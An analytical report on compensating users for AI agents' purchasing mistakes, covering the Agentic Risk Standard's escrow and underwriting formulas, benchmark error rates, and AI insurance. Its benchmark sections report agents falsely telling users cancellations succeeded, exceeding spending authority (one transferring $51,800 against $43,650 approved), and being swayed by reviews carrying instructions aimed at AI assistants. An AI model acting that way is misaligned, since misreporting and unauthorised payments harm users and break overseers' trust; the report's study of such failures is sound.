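An agent that exchanges currency or buys a plane ticket needs the user's money, called the principal in the ARS, before anyone can tell whether it will do the job properly. If the agent loses $400 of principal, refunding a $2 fee from escrow covers very little of the user's loss.

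*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a related draft standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, and Lim also worked on ARS. In one of its examples, a client hires an agent to swap one digital token for another. The agent's operator receives the client's capital at the start and must deposit the new tokens before the evaluator judges the work. If the evaluator rejects the job, the client gets the fee back, but the deposited tokens return to the operator and nothing in the example returns the client's capital.

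ARS adds two protections for the user. One is collateral, money that the agent's company locks up and forfeits if the agent fails. The other is an underwriter, a third party that charges the user a premium and promises to cover the rest of the loss.

### A $10 exchange, step by step

In the main example, a user called Andy tells his assistant to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars by a deadline and to offer a 50-cent fee, payable on success. The assistant hires another company's "business agent" for the job.

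1. The business agent asks for a $2 fee instead. The assistant agrees, and both sign a hash of the final terms. Every later message must include that hash, so neither side can rely on a different version.
2. The assistant locks the $2 in escrow.
3. The business agent requests the $10. An underwriter assesses the risk and offers cover for a 20-cent premium, provided that the business agent posts $1 of collateral.
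4. Andy pays the premium, and the business agent locks up the $1.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10. Either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
6. The business agent makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt as evidence.
7. An evaluator compares the evidence with the signed agreement and records a pass or a fail.
8. After a pass, the business agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. After a fail, Andy gets the fee back. If the policy covers that kind of failure, he can also claim his loss up to the policy's limit, and the business agent can lose its collateral.

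If Andy declines to pay the premium, or the business agent refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the full risk.

The table shows each party's gain or loss, assuming that the forfeited collateral goes towards Andy's claim.

| Party | The exchange succeeds | The whole $10 disappears and the policy covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Pays the $2 fee and the 20-cent premium | Loses the 20-cent premium |
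| The business agent's company | Earns $2 | Loses $1 and earns no fee |
| The underwriter | Earns 20 cents | Loses $8.80 |

Under this arrangement, the company whose agent lost the money bears only a tenth of the loss, and Andy buys the rest of his protection himself. Including the lost fee, a failure leaves the company only $3 worse off than a success would, which is a weak incentive to prevent a $10 loss. An underwriter could strengthen that incentive by demanding more collateral from companies with bad records.

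Andy also has no protection against his own assistant. Suppose he wanted the exchange done by Thursday and the assistant wrote "Friday" in the agreement. The business agent could deliver on Friday, pass the evaluation and keep its fee. For the standard to cover the Saturday plane ticket from the previous section, the provider of the user's shopping agent would have to take the business agent's role. It would have to sign an agreement that specified a Friday flight and post the collateral itself.

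### How the underwriter sets its terms

The amounts in Andy's example are only illustrations, but ARS comes with a simple pricing model. The underwriter first estimates the probability of failure:

q = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp

Here p is the true probability that the job ends in a failure the policy covers, and q is the underwriter's estimate of it. The false-negative rate, fn, is how often the underwriter mistakes a bad job for a good one, and the false-positive rate, fp, is how often it mistakes a good job for a bad one. If the underwriter makes neither error, q equals p. False positives inflate the estimate most for reliable agents. If an agent fails 2% of the time, fp is 5% and fn is zero, the estimate is 6.9%, more than three times the true risk.

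The estimate determines the collateral:

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (q − m)))

D = c × M

M is the principal, D is the collateral, and c is the share of the principal that the agent's company must lock up. The constant e is about 2.718. The midpoint, m, is the estimated risk at which the company must lock up half the principal, and the steepness, s, controls how sharply the share rises around that point.

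The premium then depends on the money that the collateral doesn't cover:

Π = q × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Π is the premium, and λ is the loading, which the underwriter adds to cover capital, running costs and profit. A loading of 0.5 makes the premium 50% higher than the expected payout.

In Andy's case, $1 of collateral leaves $9 uncovered. A 20-cent premium is about 2.2% of $9, so q × (1 + λ) must be about 2.2%. The underwriter would expect one such exchange in 45 to fail if the loading is zero, or about one in 68 if it is 0.5.

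The collateral formula has an odd effect on premiums. The next table applies the formulas to a $10 job with no loading, a midpoint of 20% and a steepness of 10, one of the settings the designers tried.

| Estimated probability of failure | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.42 | $0.17 |
| 20% | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 40% | $8.81 | $0.48 |
| 60% | $9.82 | $0.11 |

The premium rises with risk at first, then falls as collateral replaces the underwriter's money. An agent that fails more than half the time has a lower premium than one that fails once in 50 jobs. The underwriter loses nothing by this, but a user who took a low premium as a sign of a reliable agent would be wrong. Large collateral could also mislead users, who might take it as a sign of the company's confidence when it means that the underwriter considers the agent risky.

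### What the simulation found

The designers ran these formulas on 5,000 simulated jobs involving users' money. The median job was about $55, and the average probability of failure was 15%. Each simulated user estimated the risk from 100 past jobs, with random error, and bought cover if the expected loss was larger than the premium. Agent companies nearly always posted a small amount of collateral but rarely posted the full principal. When a company refused, half the users went ahead without cover and the other half cancelled.

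With accurate estimates and no loading on the premium, 44.6% of users bought cover, and users' losses were 61% lower than without an underwriter. The underwriter lost $1,412. With a loading of 1.0, which doubles the premium, only 12.6% of users bought cover, and losses were 24% lower than without an underwriter. The underwriter made a profit at every loading from 0.1 upwards, and its largest profit was $9,431, at a loading of 0.6.

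Underestimating risk left the underwriter deep in debt. With no loading and no false positives, an underwriter that missed every bad job finished at −$67,483. Take-up rose to 82% in that case because the first formula gives an estimate of zero, which makes the cover free. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% when the underwriter heavily underestimated risk, but the simulated underwriter keeps paying claims however much it owes, and a real one would have stopped.

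### How far to trust the numbers

The 61% figure leaves out premiums, because the simulation records a covered user's loss as zero whatever the user paid for cover. Suppose Andy's $10 exchange has a 2.2% chance of failing and the premium includes no loading. He would lose 22 cents on average without cover and pay 20 cents with it. The simulation would record a 100% reduction in his losses, although he is only 2 cents better off on average, and those 2 cents come from the business agent's collateral. He also gains certainty, which would matter far more on the $10,000 exchange that Lichtenberg describes.

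An underwriter needs a positive loading to stay solvent, but the $1,412 deficit that the designers cite as proof may just be bad luck. Under their equations, the underwriter breaks even on average if its estimate q is accurate: for each covered job, it collects q × (M − D) and has a probability p of paying out M − D. The deficit is 28 cents a job and comes from a single random sequence of jobs. A rough calculation from the assumed distributions suggests that luck alone could easily move the final balance by $2,000 or more in either direction, so another sequence might well have ended in profit. The underwriter needs a loading to pay its staff and to survive a bad run, which can bankrupt a company that only breaks even on average.

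The designers chose the 15% failure rate to test the mechanism. It isn't based on measurements, and they don't present it as realistic. It is nearly seven times the rate implied by Andy's premium, and at 15% the fair price for covering his $9 would be $1.35. The collateral settings are also uncalibrated, and users' losses fell by between 16% and 44% depending on those settings alone.

The simulation also treats every failure as independent, so it can't show what happens when a faulty update makes thousands of agents fail on the same day. The simulated agents don't become more careful when their companies have more to lose. The designers report that failures fell by 12% to 23% in the loading tests, and say this is because the collateral requirement stopped risky jobs from going ahead. That is a benefit, but most of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded, since very few agents in the simulation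 fail more than half the time. The results don't include the value of that lost work.

### Who decides that the agent failed

Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research, one of the designers, told Fortune that under ARS "user protection is deterministic, not probabilistic". This is a fair description of what happens after the evaluator records a fail, but the verdict can be as uncertain as in any other dispute. A bank receipt proves that somebody exchanged $10 before the deadline, but not that Andy got an acceptable rate, which his agreement doesn't mention. The evaluator would also have to judge whether the holiday hotel was "near the beach", the kind of question American Express avoids by excluding subjective requests.

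ARS requires an evaluator but lets the parties choose one. Under ERC-8183 the client can be the evaluator, which would let a dishonest client reject a finished report, keep it and take back the fee. An evaluator working for the provider or the underwriter would instead be tempted to approve bad work. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily, and their draft provides no way to appeal.

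Evaluation also has to be very cheap. Under ARS, an evaluator must approve every job, not only disputed ones, before the fee can be released. At $18 an hour, one minute of a person's time costs 30 cents, which is more than Andy's premium. For small purchases, software would have to do nearly all the evaluation.

Two later designs restrict automatic payment to claims that software can settle. The first, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), is from a Carnegie Mellon team led by a different Hua. It covers objective rules, such as "never send money to account 183509", but not subjective ones, such as "never send money to people I don't like". The provider deposits a reserve and makes specific promises, such as paying only merchants on an approved list. A user who makes a claim posts a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails.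 An independent verifier runs a fixed program on the agent's records. If the provider doesn't produce matching records within three days, the user wins.

Even with objective rules, the program found a violation in only 63.6% of the test runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when agents stored users' permissions and their own actions as structured data instead of leaving them in conversation. The false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4%, respectively. If 1,000 jobs all went through the original check and 22 contained a violation, the program would, at these rates, catch about 14 bad jobs and wrongly flag about 66 good ones. Requiring a bond should keep most users with good jobs from claiming, but that many errors would still be a concern when each verdict moves money automatically.

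*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the second design, which pays automatically only when signed receipts establish both the damage and the amount. Claims that the contract covers but that are unclear go to an arbitrator. The agent's operator first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring deleted data from a backup, and the user claims only for what remains. This resembles the American Express condition that a customer try to return the goods first.

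Bindschaedler and colleagues also require collateral equal to the largest possible payout, so their scheme doesn't need an underwriter to bear the loss. This makes the promise more reliable but much more expensive. A provider with 100,000 open purchases of $400 tickets would have to lock up $40 million, compared with $4 million if it posted the 10% in Andy's example. Their scheme also excludes irreversible transfers, which would probably rule out many stablecoin payments.

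### Who would be the underwriter

t54 is an obvious candidate. It sells what t54 Labs' *t54 Expands AI Agent Finance Partnerships with Three MOUs* (2026) calls "risk and underwriting infrastructure", so it would benefit commercially if companies adopted the standard it helped to design. Its founder, Chandler Fang, has hinted that it might pay claims itself. Asked what would happen if a transaction went wrong, he replied that "we will honour it for you", according to Crowdfund Insider's *t54’s Building The Trust Layer For Agentic Commerce*. But the three partnerships that t54 announced in October are exploratory. They concern checks on agents' identity, authority and risk, and none commits t54 to reimbursing anyone.

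Start-ups may also lack the money. t54 raised $5 million in its seed round, and Harbor, another start-up in the field, started with $10 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Established insurers have far more capital, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, finds that they have largely not priced the risk from agents and are increasingly excluding it.

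American Express may be the closest existing fit for the underwriter's role, because it already reviews claims, has the money to pay them and decides which agents to register. It could ask those agents' providers for collateral. Any underwriter would find it harder to recover a large payout from the model's developer. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

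Users would also need to know where the underwriter keeps its reserves. ARS allows an underwriter to lock them in a vault that pays valid claims automatically, but doesn't require it. Without a vault, Andy depends on the underwriter being willing and able to pay, much as he would have depended on the provider.

Any of these companies would need to know how often agents fail at jobs like Andy's before it could quote him a sensible premium. Fang told Lichtenberg that the paper is a first step and that later research should work out the risk for different uses.

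## What a promise to compensate would cost the provider

To work out the cost of promising to refund unintended transactions, a provider would have to estimate how many purchases its agents make, as well as how often they fail. It would also need to estimate the price of those purchases, how much of the money users can get back from the shops, and the cost of investigating a claim. The calculation is easy, but the numbers are harder to find because agents have been spending real money for such a short time.

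### Building the price

For one user over one month, the price is:

price = n × e × (v × u × (1 + λ) + h)

Here n is the number of purchases, e is the share that go wrong in a way the promise covers, and v is their average value. The unrecovered share, u, is the part of that value the user can't get back through a return or refund. λ is the loading, as in the Agentic Risk Standard, and h is the cost of handling one claim.

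Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 20 purchases a month at an average of $60, and that when one goes wrong, returns and refunds recover 60% of the money. Suppose also that the loading is 30% and each claim costs $5 to handle.

| Per user, per month | 1% of purchases unintended | 0.1% of purchases unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Unintended purchases | 0.2 | 0.02 |
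| Unrecovered loss, at $24 each | $4.80 | $0.48 |
| Loading | $1.44 | $0.14 |
| Claims handling | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Price | $7.24 | $0.72 |
| Price as a share of spending | 0.6% | 0.06% |

Regulation II lets debit card issuers collect 0.05% of each purchase to cover fraud losses. A promise to compensate would cost about twelve times that share of spending at the higher error rate, and about the same share at the lower one. The cost would equal the Regulation II allowance if agents made one covered mistake in roughly 1,200 purchases.

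The price also depends on how much each claim costs to handle and whether purchases can be returned. If handling a claim cost $50, still a little below the rough estimate for British scam claims, the price at a 1% error rate would rise to $16.24. The provider would then spend twice as much on investigating mistakes as on paying for them. One nonrefundable $400 plane ticket a month would add $5.25 at the same error rate, nearly as much as covering all 20 ordinary purchases at the lower handling cost.

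The $5 figure assumes that the provider can settle most claims from its own records. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that tests merchants' websites instead of agents, gives an example where those records might not be enough. An agent with a fixed budget has to book three nights at a resort. The rate page lists a nightly price, labeled as including a mandatory charge, but gives no information about tax. When the agent decides, the only record of what the page showed is the agent's own. If the bill later exceeds the budget, someone has to work out whether the agent misread the page or the resort left something out.

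The error rate e also depends on what triggers compensation. A promise that covers only transactions that break a spending limit will have a much lower e than a broader promise.

### How often agents get purchases wrong

Tests published in 2026 give failure rates from about 1% to well over half, depending on the model and the job.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models money to buy information for financial decisions. The models attempted 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom set traps, and 76 research questions with live data. Three models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Nine of the 12 fell for a trap at least once. Most of the successful traps were simple ones in which the seller charged again for the same thing or quoted more than its list price.

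One failure in 80 tasks is 1.25%, close to the higher rate in the example. But 80 tasks are too few to determine the price, because the result is statistically compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to nearly 7%. An agent would have to make about 3,000 purchases in a row without a mistake before anyone could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that the models wasted between $21.0 (Claude Fable 5.2) and $70.8 (GPT-6 Luna) of every $100. No provider could afford to refund that much. But these figures include the cost of running the model, and they count a research answer that misses half the available points as half wasted. A user would have trouble claiming a refund for an incomplete answer.

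The test most like buying a coat is *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), in which agents book or buy the cheapest option that meets the user's requirement, within a budget and without unwanted extras. All 17 models had openly available weights, and Liu switched off or reduced their step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest commercial agents would probably do better. Across 1,510 test scenarios, the best model chose correctly 90% of the time and exceeded its spending authority 3% of the time. One of the smallest chose correctly 24% of the time and exceeded its authority 16% of the time. A simple rule-based program got everything right, so the tasks were possible.

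Sponsored labels and countdown timers barely changed what the agents chose, but reviews containing instructions aimed at AI assistants lowered the overall success rate by 8 percentage points. Not all of that drop came from bad purchases, because Liu counts a scenario as a success only if the agent also protects the user's personal details and reports honestly.

Liu also tested whether agents could cancel a service when the website tried to talk them out of it. In 184 of 440 failed cancellations, the agent told the user that it had succeeded. A provider should expect some compensation claims for these failures to arrive months late, after the user notices the charges.

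Agents are more likely to fail when a purchase has more conditions. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) asks agents to fill a basket within a budget using coupons. The best model failed nearly 40% of the tasks, even though it passed more than 83% of the checks in each category. Agents broke any single condition only about 5% to 7% of the time, and the failures came mainly from the number of conditions in each task. If each condition fails independently 5% of the time, an agent will meet both conditions in "size 8, less than $80" about 90% of the time. For a request with ten conditions, which a family holiday could easily have, it will meet all of them only about 60% of the time.

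Agents also make large payments without permission. *Bank-World* (2026) tests them on banking work that requires them to wait for approval of a specific payment and amount. On nine tasks, Google's Gemini broke this rule in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it acted, OpenAI's Sol in 13 of 63, and Anthropic's Opus in 11 of 61. Grok, from xAI, didn't break it in any of 67. In one case, Gemini had approval to transfer only $43,650. It read that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway.

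### Why a failed test isn't a claim

None of these percentages should be used in the formula without adjustment. Test designers look for tasks that agents find difficult, because a test that every model passes isn't much use. They also count failures that would cost a user little or nothing.

| What the agent does wrong | What a user could reasonably claim |
|---|---|
| Gives up without buying anything | Nothing, since no money moved |
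| Picks a suitable option that costs 10–25% more than the best one | The difference at most |
| Misses the best coupon | Probably a few dollars |
| Pays off a debt in full when only an instalment was due | The cost of being without the money |
| Pays more than the approved amount | The excess |
| Pays twice for the same thing | The second payment |

Several of these rows come from the tests. Opus paid two suppliers' whole remaining balances in 5 of 8 attempts at one task, sending $21,320 more than it should have. That money was due to the suppliers later anyway, so the real loss would be much smaller unless paying early left the business short of cash. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), agents produced exactly the right shopping cart 30% to 57% of the time, but some of the failures happened because the agent never found an item. One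 model gave up on 4 of 17 complicated baskets.

Security tests have a similar problem. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that they usually measure whether somebody can manipulate an agent, not whether the manipulation takes money from the user.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose an agent fails 10% of difficult shopping tasks, as the best model in Liu's test did, and never fails easy ones. If one in five real purchases is that difficult, 2% of its purchases go wrong. If users catch half of those mistakes when they approve the cart, and half of the rest cost enough to be worth claiming, the claim rate is 0.5% and the price is $3.62 a month. If users stop approving each purchase, as OpenAI eventually intends, the claim rate doubles.

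A benchmark could also make agents look safer than they are. Fraudsters can study a popular agent and keep changing their methods, while the traps in a test stay the same. Some users will also claim compensation for purchases they merely regret.

Records of real losses have the opposite weakness. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, some of which cost thousands of dollars. In a typical case, an agent kept retrying something that cost a few cents each time. But Khan acknowledges that the catalogue can't give a rate of overruns, because Khan looked only for overruns and doesn't know how many agents stayed within budget.

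The best evidence would be a provider's own count of purchases, complaints and refunds. No provider seems to have published one.

### Estimating losses from an agent's records

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose trace-economic underwriting, a way to price the risk of agents before anybody has a history of claims. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's actions and messages on one job. The same model can be harmless in one job and ruinous in another, so Xu and colleagues price each combination of customer, task and trace instead of setting one premium for the product.

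Fixed rules turn the trace into a sum of money:

1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting.
2. It scores the action's risk, r = α × (a weighted sum of four other scores). The first number, α, measures how hard the action is to undo: 0 for reading a page, 0.8 for sending an email, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. The other four cover how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job it happened, and how clearly the record would show that the agent caused a loss.
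3. It combines the actions into one score, R, which is 60% the average risk and 40% the average of the riskiest actions. One dangerous step therefore counts even in a long and mostly harmless job.
4. It converts R into a probability of failure, p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)), using default constants that an insurer should adjust for each kind of work.
5. It multiplies p by the likely size of the loss, after subtracting the part that the customer has agreed to bear and applying the policy's limit. It also reduces the result if the cause would be hard to prove.

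The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

P = (1 + θ) × E + λ × T

E is the expected loss and T is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The constants θ and λ set the size of the two loadings. In practice, a small administration fee is added.

In the worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions are harmless, and nearly all of the risk comes from the conversion, which overwrites real records without a trial run. The risk score R is 0.29, which gives a probability of loss p of 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. Hardly anyone would buy cover at that price for one job. The score is more useful as an alarm, because the software can calculate it just before the conversion and stop the agent until a person has reviewed the step.

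Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a single premium for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, and pricing by trace reduced that error to $569. The single premium also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, so they would leave and the insurer would keep only the riskiest ones.

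On the real traces, stopping the agent for review reduced losses, but accurate prices did not. Software that requested a review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the reviewer's time sent 18.8% of jobs to review and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Reviewing every job that used a dangerous type of tool required more reviews and prevented less loss.

The same rule applies to shopping. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss on a $60 purchase is 24 cents, and the half minute a user spends answering a question is worth 15 cents at $18 an hour. Asking before every ordinary purchase is barely worthwhile, and only if the question catches most mistakes. Asking before buying a nonrefundable $400 ticket could save up to $4 in expected losses.

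The $569 figure makes the pricing results look more reliable than they are. In the simulation, the software generates each trace from the job's true probability of failure plus some noise, so a formula based on the trace will almost certainly recover that probability. The method did much worse on 5,000 real coding traces. Given one job that failed and one that succeeded, it rated the failed job as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 68% for a neural network.

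The dollar losses on the real traces come from the rules, so they aren't real losses either. An expert accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels unchanged, but the reviewers found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues say their results can rank different policies but can't set final rates.

The method would also need a lot of adjustment before it could price the risk of a coat purchase. Its default settings treat a completed payment as just as hard to undo as the database conversion, so a shopping trip with nine searches and one payment would also have a roughly one in five probability of failure. Its scenario for web and support tasks assumes an average claim of $13,400. The smallest loss in its list of public incidents is $31, from a shopping bot's purchase, presumably of Fowler's eggs.

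Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price coverage only for an agent with a defined role, where it knows the agent's tasks and permissions and can compare one job with another. A personal agent that both writes code and books flights doesn't have such a role. Its provider could still treat shopping as a separate role with its own spending limits and records, roughly as a wallet does.

Xu and colleagues also calculate that a provider could afford to absorb the cost if the extra sales from the promise exceeded it. For a $20 subscription, a cost of $7.24 per customer would require about 36% more sales, and a cost of 72 cents about 4%, ignoring the expense of serving the new customers. They regard an increase above 35% as unlikely.

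### One fault, thousands of claims

Everything so far concerns the average loss. A provider also needs enough money for a month that is much worse than average.

Suppose a provider has a million users like the one in the example, with a 1% error rate. Those users make 20 million purchases a month, of which 200,000 go wrong, and the provider pays out $4.8 million. If the mistakes are unrelated, the monthly total will rarely differ from the average by more than about 1%, so the provider can pay claims out of income and needs only a small reserve.

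A faulty update that makes 100,000 agents buy the wrong $400 ticket would add $40 million in claims, which is more than eight months of ordinary claims. The 30% loading brings in $1.44 million a month. Even if the provider saved all of it, collecting $40 million would take more than two years, and the fault could easily happen before then.

If such a fault happens once every five years, it adds only 67 cents per user to the average monthly cost, bringing it to $5.47. But the provider needs about $45 million available in the month when it happens. If it has less than that and no insurance, it has a one-in-60 chance of running out of money each month, or nearly one in five over a year.

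Signing up more users doesn't make the average claim much more predictable if one fault can hit every customer at once. Xu and colleagues show that in this case the variance of the average claim never falls below q × (1 − q) × G², where q is the chance of the fault and G is the difference between the average claim in a bad month and in a normal one. In this example, q is 1/60 and G is $40, so the standard deviation stays above $5.12 per user, almost as large as the average cost. If mistakes were unrelated, the standard deviation would shrink towards zero as the number of users grew.

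Updates sometimes change an agent's behaviour for everyone. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and withdrew the change a week later. The million users in the example would make nearly five million purchases in a week.

Insuring many providers may not spread the risk much, because most of them depend on the same few models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market. Many companies that build on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it helps less when the model makes an error that is hard to notice, such as misreading dates, because companies don't switch until they notice the error.

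*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a faulty model is harder to insure against than a hurricane. Insurers can write contracts around a hurricane's name, date and measured strength, but no outside event marks when a model's failure began, and there is no obvious scale for its severity. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer, but can't easily price a failure that affects many customers through the same AI company.

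Holding capital against such events could require a loading far above 30%. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of businesses adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected losses, extreme losses, expenses and capital. At that multiplier, the example's $4.80 becomes $14.16 a month, or 1.2% of spending. The multiplier is an assumption, not a market price, but it shows how much the cost depends on years with extreme losses.

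Xu and colleagues also simulated insurers that charge too little for extreme losses. With a premium formula like the Agentic Risk Standard's, premiums covered claims and administration in only 1.7% of simulated portfolios. Adding 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to the premium raised this to 23.8%. In a comparable test that added the full average, the figure was 79.8%. None of these insurers had outside capital or insurance of their own. Higher premiums also drove buyers away. With the 30% addition, about 15% of customers bought cover, compared with 57% under the cheaper formula using the same information from traces.

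### What insurers cover and exclude

Many businesses are losing any insurance they had for AI. Ordinary policies used to leave AI unmentioned, so policyholders could argue that its mistakes were covered. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several insurers have also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of these.

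Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and that most clients haven't checked. These exclusions matter more to a provider whose agent buys the wrong ticket, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government interventions to help a market for AI insurance develop.

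Cyber insurance is a poor substitute because most policies pay after a security event, such as a break-in or an attack on a server, and an agent buying the wrong size of coat isn't one. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording to deal with agents.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. One, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), started in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. According to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, AIUC sets a safety standard for agents, has auditors try to make them fail, and offers insurance priced on the results. Its customers are businesses, and the failures it gives as examples are leaked personal data and wrong tax information, not shopping mistakes.

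*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also led by AIUC staff, argues for a market in which AIUC would do well. It proposes a formula much like the one at the start of this section. The insurer multiplies the size of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent, adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous losses, and divides it by one minus the profit margin. Insurers would use test results until they had enough claims data. They would also offer discounts of up to 25% for good safeguards, as cyber insurers do.

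Armilla, a Canadian start-up, sells the product closest to a provider's promise. Besides liability insurance, it offers AI vendors a performance guarantee backed by a group of reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. According to Michael Giuliano of the risk adviser McGill and Partners, quoted in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), the guarantee pays if a chatbot goes outside its defined parameters and causes a financial loss, whereas under a typical errors-and-omissions policy the customer would have to sue the technology company first. Such a guarantee could cover an agent that broke a spending limit, but a badly chosen hotel would be harder to classify as outside "defined parameters".

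Harbor, the start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the losses that remain, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That would combine insurance with the kind of control that worked best in Xu and colleagues' tests.

Actuaries have reason to be cautious about setting premiums for AI agents. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way twice, so it is hard to establish what happened and harder still to predict how often it will happen again. Past claims also go out of date quickly, because a provider may replace its model several times before an insurer has collected a year of data, and the new model may make more or fewer errors. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insurer should reassess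 the risk after every major model upgrade.

Insurers have published almost nothing about what they charge, and none appears to list a rate for covering purchases by consumers' agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the existing AI policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow, with limits of up to $50 million.

A provider that could pay its ordinary claims from income would mainly want insurance for the month with the faulty update. A policy that paid for losses between, say, $5 million and $50 million would cover most of the $40 million bill. But the same report advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, because too many customers could claim at once. With that exclusion, the provider would have to pay the $40 million itself or persuade the model's developer to pay.

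## How the cost would reach users, and how users would respond

A provider that compensates users for its agents' mistakes, directly or through insurance, will try to recover the cost from its users. The share of the cost that reaches users as higher prices, called pass-through, depends mainly on how readily they would leave and whether rivals bear the same cost.

### Why prices rarely rise by exactly the cost

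Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million subscribers paying $20 a month. Serving each one costs $10 a month, and the provider loses 100,000 subscribers for every $1 it adds to the price. A new law then makes the provider pay for unintended transactions, which costs it another $4 per subscriber per month.

| Price after the law | Subscribers | Profit per subscriber | Total monthly profit |
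|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1,000,000 | $6 | $6.0 million |
| $22 | 800,000 | $8 | $6.4 million |
| $24 | 600,000 | $10 | $6.0 million |

The provider does best by passing on $2 of the $4 cost. It absorbs the rest because charging the full $4 would lose too many subscribers.

In the table, rivals keep their prices the same. Suppose instead that they adjust them, and that 80 of every 100 people who leave the first provider go to one similar rival. If the law covers both companies, each can raise its price with less fear of losing users to the other, and both end up charging about $23.33, a pass-through of 83%. If the law covers only the first provider, it charges about $22.40. The rival has no new costs but still raises its price by about 95 cents, because its competitor has become more expensive.

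When many providers sell nearly identical products, prices are already close to cost. If all of them bear a new cost, none can absorb much of it, so users pay nearly all of it, but a provider that bears the cost alone can pass on almost none of it.

These examples count only the cost of the promise, but users may also value it. If every subscriber valued it at $4 a month, the first provider could charge $24 without losing any of them. If they valued it at $6 because they strongly dislike the risk of losing money, the provider's best price would be $25, and the price increase would exceed the cost of the promise.

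### Five ways to charge

In the earlier example of 20 purchases a month, with 1% going wrong, covering mistakes cost $7.24 per user, or about 36 cents per purchase. At that rate, someone who makes five purchases a month costs the provider $1.81, and someone who makes 35 costs it $12.67. Who pays the difference depends on how the provider charges.

| Way of charging | Who subsidises whom | Incentives that remain |
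|---|---|---|
| Higher subscription for everyone | Light users subsidise heavy users; at $7.24 each, the five-purchase user overpays by $5.43 | The provider saves money by preventing mistakes, but users pay nothing extra for risky purchases |
| Charge per purchase | With a flat charge, buyers of cheap goods subsidise buyers of expensive ones; with a percentage, buyers of returnable goods subsidise buyers of nonrefundable tickets | The provider still gains from prevention, and users have a reason to make fewer purchases |
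| Commission from merchants | People who shop without agents subsidise those who use them, if shops raise prices for everyone | The provider gains from prevention, but also from favouring shops that pay more |
| Paid protection tier | Within the tier, careful users subsidise careless ones; everyone else bears their own losses | The provider has little financial reason to prevent mistakes that affect users outside the tier |
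| Hidden prices, such as spending limits, extra confirmations and blocked categories | Users who need the restricted purchases give up the most, even if they are careful | The provider can reduce claims by preventing purchases instead of improving the agent |

A flat charge of 36 cents is trivial on a $60 coat but adds 7% to a $5 purchase. A percentage charge avoids this problem, and a rate of 0.6% would raise the same amount in the example.

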